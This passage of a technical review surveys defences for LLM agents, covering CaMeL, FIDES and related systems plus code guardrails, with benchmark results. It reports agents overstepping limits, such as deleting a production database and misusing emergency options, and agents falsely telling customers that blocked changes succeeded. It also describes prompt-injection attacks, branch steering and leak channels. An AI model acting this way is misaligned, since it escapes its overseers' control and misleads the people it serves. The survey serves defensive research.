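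Like FORGE, FIDES treats everything in the model's context as an influence, so the model's output gets the joined label of all of it. A single untrusted email would therefore block every later consequential call. To prevent this, FIDES puts any result that would make the context's label stricter into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name:

| Planner's call | What the planner receives | Context |
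|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=1)` | `#email_0.body` | trusted |
| `query_llm("Bob's address?", #email_0.body)` | `#answer_0` | trusted |
| `send_email(to=#answer_0, …)` | a denial, because the recipient is untrusted | trusted |

If the user had typed Bob's address, the email would go out, and it could even include a summary of the untrusted message. The planner could also open that message with a tool called `inspect`, but the planner's context would then become untrusted, and the rule on consequential calls would deny even a reminder to the address the user typed. Labels on individual values therefore allow more actions than FORGE's graph of whole messages. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

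### When the next step depends on the data

Some requests, such as "if one of my last three emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar", require the agent to read something before it can choose its next action. A CaMeL program can handle this with an `if`. In FIDES, the planner asks the quarantined model for a yes/no answer and reads only that answer. Constrained decoding guarantees the answer's format, and the label records that the value carries one bit, so a policy can accept it. A further query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

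One bit is too little to carry a hidden instruction, but an attacker can still turn a "no" into a "yes" and supply a false date. Combining two yes/no answers also gives the same label as one answer, so ten questions could let in ten bits without changing the label. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

Untrusted data can still influence which actions in a CaMeL program run, but it cannot add new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this influence branch steering. How much this limit protects the user depends on what the branches do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that fake buttons on a screen can lead an agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give an extreme case in *The LLMbda Calculus*. A user asked a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the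 privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which tool ran, and two attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off.

Costa and colleagues classed 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this sense, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office tasks.

### Utility and security on AgentDojo

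CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its headline configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Yu and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations.

The loss has two sources: the difficulty of writing a working program in advance, and the calls that the policies deny. Garby and colleagues separated them by rerunning CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each:

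| CaMeL | Utility, GPT-5.2 | Utility, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| Policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

The checks cut utility by about half and stopped few additional attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a call that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed plan is usually enough. The checks still matter for the other 47, where the plan already contains a suitable call and only its arguments need to change, because an attacker who knows how CaMeL works would concentrate on those.

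Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES with GPT-4o show how much hiding values helps:

| Setting | Plain agent | Plain agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because its policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context, so a plain agent's score does not drop there, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel rose to 68%. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, which fits their best case, in which FIDES with o1 and policy checks off did only 6.3% worse than the plain agent. But with GPT-4o and the checks on, the average over the four settings drops from 84% to 50%.

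Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the plain agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks. The 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing.

CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models with CaMeL's policy checks off on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that utility averaged 24.9% with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent. Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of runs. Still, only 20 attacks succeeded in 13,935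 runs, because a program that doesn't run can't do harm.

CaMeL compares less favourably on newly written attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that these succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, whose utility was 27.5%. PromptArmor, which uses additional model calls to clean or check the text, let 7.5% through and kept 90% utility. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that can do little damage, but it does not limit what a stronger attack could achieve.

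CaMeL also uses more tokens and time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as without a defence. On 200 cases with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per run with CaMeL and 6.3 without it. Much of the delay comes from faulty programs, because the privileged model has to write a new program each time one fails. Xu and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of repair, and their runs averaged 93,700 tokens with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence.

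### False values and hidden channels

A label records where a value came from but not whether it is true. An attacker can write an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent will still send that summary to the right person. A policy could require the message text to be trusted as well, but that would rule out sending any summary of an email.

The problem is worst with requests such as "pay the bill in this file", where a forged account number gets the same label as the genuine one. FIDES blocks such payments whether or not there is an attack, as NOMOS did. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers excluded this kind of attack from their threat model.

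Information can also leak out without being copied. Garby and colleagues describe a program that reveals whether an account balance is above a limit, even though CaMeL labels the balance as secret. It starts with two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both set to true:

| Next line | Balance above the limit | Balance below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > limit: tmp = False` | `tmp` is false and secret | `tmp` is true and public |
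| `if tmp: rich = False` | skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | runs, so `rich` is false and public |
| `if rich: send_email(…)` | sends the email | sends nothing |

The email goes out exactly when the balance is high, yet `rich` is labeled public in both cases. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only when an assignment runs, and here the information leaks through an assignment that is skipped. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, because the privileged model writes the program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Still, CaMeL cannot guarantee secrecy for every program the model might write.

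A second leak is outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked a run is one bit of information, and CaMeL's retry loop, which doesn't track labels, can repeat the test until it has leaked a whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found an ordinary bug in which inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made the result trusted.

FIDES provides a narrower guarantee, called explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from passing secret data along directly, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, when it calls them, or how much data it sends. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

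Garby and colleagues built an agent on a stronger guarantee, using a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They proved in Lean that secret inputs don't affect the probabilities of a program's public results unless the program deliberately relabels data. The theorem doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

### Lowering a label

Labels only get stricter as data moves through a system, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents. The number of agents, their connections and the distribution of tools strongly affected how much utility was lost, but no design prevented the loss entirely, so someone has to be able to lower a label at some point.

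Usually that is the user, who approves a call that the policy would deny. Willison warns that people who face such requests all day start saying yes to everything. But agents without labels often ask for approval too, before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore object to comparing FIDES without any approvals to an undefended agent that may act freely. They measured how much each agent could do without asking, using AgentDojo and the model o3-mini:

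| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, no hidden values | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves effort but makes each decision riskier, because an instruction the user overlooks in the email becomes trusted along with the rest. The experiments don't test that risk, since they assume that users correctly judge what is legitimate.

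In Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, the model that writes the program selects what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data. On the banking tasks with MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 54.2% without endorsement and 64.6% with it, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its checks on. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsement made both the genuine payment and the forged one possible.

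### Small models and groups of agents

CapLite drops the program that small models find hard to write. The model first uses only the user's request to list the calls that will change something, and fixed code then prevents additions to that list. Recipients, amounts and similar values must appear word for word in the request. None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. Under attack, CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks and CaMeL 27.2%, but CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, less than a fifth of what CaMeL used. An undefended agent completed 50.2%. Much of that gap comes from plans that omit a necessary call, which the model cannot add once it has started reading untrusted data.

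Other extensions deal with agents that use a shell or work together. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks labels inside the shell, where a single command can mix data from many files. Its stricter mode increased running time by 25% and token use by 55% on a set of knowledge tasks.

CaMeL's separation can fail in a system with several agents, even if every agent uses it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, a user asks the system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicants from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into a message to a third agent that handles notifications. That agent's privileged model treats the message, including the hidden instruction, as its user's request, so it writes a program that also emails the data to the attacker.

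Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data can travel only in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the split lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

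## How many written rules can be enforced: the Carnegie Mellon study

CaMeL and FIDES label every value because an attacker may have written some of the text the agent reads. Most rules in a company's policy need much simpler checks. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University went through three agents' policies rule by rule and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements. For 95% of those, a simple check was enough, such as making sure that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

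### Benchmarks without rules

Hong and colleagues began by looking for policies precise enough to check. They collected 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools, and sorted them by the rules that the agent receives:

| Rules the agent receives | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Goals with key terms undefined | 19 |
| Checkable rules for every task | 5 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 |
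| Unclear | 5 |

The 68 benchmarks with no rules or only vague goals make up 85% of the total. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent passes one test by refusing to help forge a passport, although nobody has told it to put safety before obedience. Other benchmarks include an instruction to decline questions about private information but don't define "private".

The team tried to recover missing rules from the test data and often found contradictions. In one task in a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer counts as qualified, but in another task it should answer almost the same question. Engineers can't code this distinction because no stated rule explains it.

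The five benchmarks that have checkable rules for every task all test agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. The 74% figure therefore applies to agents with a fixed purpose and a short list of tools, and the share may be much lower for an assistant that can run any program.

### Six kinds of guardrail

To decide whether code could enforce a rule, Hong and colleagues checked it against six techniques. Their examples come from an airline:

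| Guardrail | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation (a check on a call's arguments) | Before a cancellation, compare the customer's ID with that of the ticket's owner |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has been authenticated |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
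| User confirmation | Have fixed code ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a prewritten summary instead of the model's own |

User confirmation closes a gap in Agent-C, where the solver learns of the customer's "yes" only because the model reports it.

The policies came from τ²-bench, from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for drivers, and from MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the team had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from the list of tools, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38. The team then set aside sentences that only give information, concern matters outside the agent's control, or make no sense with the available tools:

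| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Excluding the model-written policy would raise the share to 86%, so that policy does not inflate the result. However, ten of its "enforceable" rules can be enforced only in principle, because a medical expert would have to list, for instance, the right dosage units for each drug. Counting those ten as unenforceable lowers the total to 83 of 126, or 66%. The team made all these judgements itself but published them for others to check.

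API validation alone covers about two thirds of the enforceable rules. Only five rules, all in the medical policy, need temporal logic or information flow. Systems such as FIDES are still needed, because an attacker can do harm that the policy doesn't mention. But a company that hasn't yet built the simple checks into its tools should start with them.

### Rules that resist code

The other 33 requirements were of four kinds:

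- **Style.** The medical assistant must stay neutral and offer no medical judgement.
- **Invented information.** The airline's agent may pass on only what it learned from the customer or the tools.
- **Order of conversation.** The agent must ask for the customer's details before those of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

Code can enforce the order of tool calls, but it can't easily enforce the order of questions to a customer, because those are free text. A company could solve this by giving each stage of the conversation to a separate agent, but that means redesigning the system. It could also replace a vague rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want compensation"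 would get nothing. For vague rules like this, a neural guardrail may do less damage.

### Counting violations without changing the agent

The team then ran agents with and without guardrails on 50 airline tasks, 100 tasks for the driver's assistant and 300 medical tasks. The prompt contained the full policy in every run. In the unguarded runs, the guardrails still recorded violations but did not block them.

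Some guardrails need information that the original tools don't request. The airline's cancel function takes only a ticket number, but the check on ownership also needs the customer's ID. Adding that argument to the unguarded tool might have prompted the agent to identify the customer first, which would have changed the behaviour under study. Hong and colleagues avoided this with a replay:

1. When the agent calls the original function, the program pauses and returns to the moment before the call.
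2. It shows the model a version of the function that also asks for the customer's ID.
3. If the model makes the same call and supplies the ID, the guardrail checks it and records the verdict.
4. The program discards the replay and continues with the original call.

If the model can't supply the ID, the run counts as a violation, because the agent acted without the information needed for the check. If the model makes a different call in five further attempts, the outcome counts as unknown.

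The results were as follows. The medical tasks appear twice because the team tested two unguarded versions, one with eight specific tools and one with two general tools for web requests:

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, unguarded | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
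| Driver's assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, general tools | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

In another 50 medical tasks, the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Violations occurred in 62% of runs with the specific tools and 78% with the general ones.

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if guardrails had no effect on success. GPT-4o's 12-point gain is a net six tasks out of 50, which could easily be luck. Success clearly rose for the driver's assistant. On the medical tasks, the gain is significant only when compared with the unguarded agent using the specific tools, and that agent did worse with them than with the general tools. There is good evidence that guardrails don't cause a large loss of utility, but 50 airline tasks are too few to rule out a moderate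 one.

### What "zero violations" covers

The violation rate was zero in every test with the guardrails on. This follows from the design, because the code that counts violations in the unguarded runs blocks the same calls in the guarded runs.

The zero covers only the encoded rules. On the medical tasks, the team added guardrails for 23 of the 57 requirements in scope. CAR-bench's own compliance measure, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 83% to 97% with the guardrails, so some runs apparently still broke the policy.

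The ownership check relies on the model to supply the customer's ID, much as AgentCore's refund rule relies on it for the order date. If an agent serving a stranger copied the owner's ID from the booking record, the request would presumably pass the check. Taking the ID from the customer's login, as AgentCore does with the user's role, would prevent this.

### How a refusal can help an agent finish

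*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. For example, if the agent cancels a partly flown trip, the function succeeds, the agent reports success, and nothing prompts it to reconsider. If a check refuses the call, the database stays intact and the agent receives a reason, so it can still transfer the customer to a human. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the check handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16.

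Success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks in which a check refused something. On the other 24, it rose by 5.0 points, which may be due to chance. FORGE's airline gains also occurred only on tasks with a refusal. As with NOMOS, some of the successes may come from agents that gave up.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each refusal with the reference solution. A refusal was correct if the reference solution avoided the same call:

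| Check | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The booking must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Bag changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit almost all of the gain to the cancellation check, which was never wrong. But removing it from a version with five checks lowered success by only 2 points, which makes their explanation less certain.

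An agent doesn't always recover after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a plan before it calls any tool. A program checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules, and a monitor still checks each call. After a refusal, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted way to continue. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88%, and the cost per task rose from 32 to 80 cents. The tests don't include the monitor without a plan, so they can't show how much the plan contributed.

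### Which rules merit hard enforcement

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, suggests choosing how to enforce a rule based on whether its definition is strict or fuzzy. Enforcement can be hard, meaning deterministic, or soft, meaning it depends on a trained model. The ban on cancelling flown trips is strict, so it should get hard enforcement. A ban on flattering the user is fuzzy, so soft enforcement is the best available, even though flattery can do serious harm by feeding a user's delusions.

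Companies should not rely on soft enforcement for strict rules, such as simply asking the model in a prompt to obey, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access control on the database could have prevented the deletion.

Even a strictly defined rule may not need a separate check. τ²-bench's retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, and Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from checking those calls again. This may also help explain why Yu and colleagues saw no gain in retail success. The code for a strict rule can also be wrong, as the baggage check shows, so a company should measure false refusals before it turns a check on.

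Hard rules can also conflict. Baracaldo describes a policy that forbids an agent from sending email and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user may self-harm. If denials always take precedence, as they do in Cedar, the alert never goes out. Hospitals handle such cases with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a chart that is normally off limits.

Agents can abuse such exceptions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In the sample of violations examined, agents most often used an emergency option after the normal procedure had blocked them. The tool accepted the call even though the written conditions for using the option were not met. Code therefore has to check the conditions for an exception as strictly as the rule itself.

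### Whether stronger models make enforcement unnecessary

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, or to 30% if every unknown outcome was a violation. Both models are now old, and newer ones give mixed results. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave GPT-5.6 office tasks with a target that only a forbidden tool could reach. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses "threat episodes", in which an agent that hasn't received the policy almost always makes a forbidden call. The table includes only agents that could read the rules:

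| Model | Test | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline tasks (He and colleagues) | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Threat episodes (*AgentPolicyForge*) | 13–15% |
| GPT-5.6 | Routine office tasks (Xu and Wu) | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | Tasks that can't be finished within the rules (Lee and colleagues) | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Same tasks as GLM 5.3 | 90% |

GPT-5.6's record covers 840 runs but only 14 tasks, and the prompt stated the rules and named the forbidden tool. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that where a rule appears matters. Across 12 open-weight models, agents broke a rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal document. When the software also pressed the agent to finish, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. In 98% of the document cases under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work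 tool, so making sure that agents see the rule would prevent few of these violations.

A larger model doesn't necessarily follow rules more reliably either. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a check on airline rules raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. On another benchmark, the check had to judge from free text whether a task was due, and it lowered the smaller model's success rate from 63% to 55%.

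A company should therefore measure how often its own agent breaks rules, but a low rate doesn't prove that checks in code are unnecessary. An agent that breaks a rule once in a thousand requests will break it about ten times if it handles 10,000 requests a day. When code can decide exactly whether a rule has been broken and a violation is expensive, the check is worth having even for a very good model.

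Current models also make mistakes that these checks don't address. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in a simulated company whose gateway blocked every change. The best four, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, committed at least one violation in 22–24% of runs. Of all 2,304 answered runs, only 13 involved an action against a stated policy, but 290 contained a false claim. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model told the customer that the change had gone through. For routine actions, a response template would prevent this, because code would write the customer's message from the actual result.
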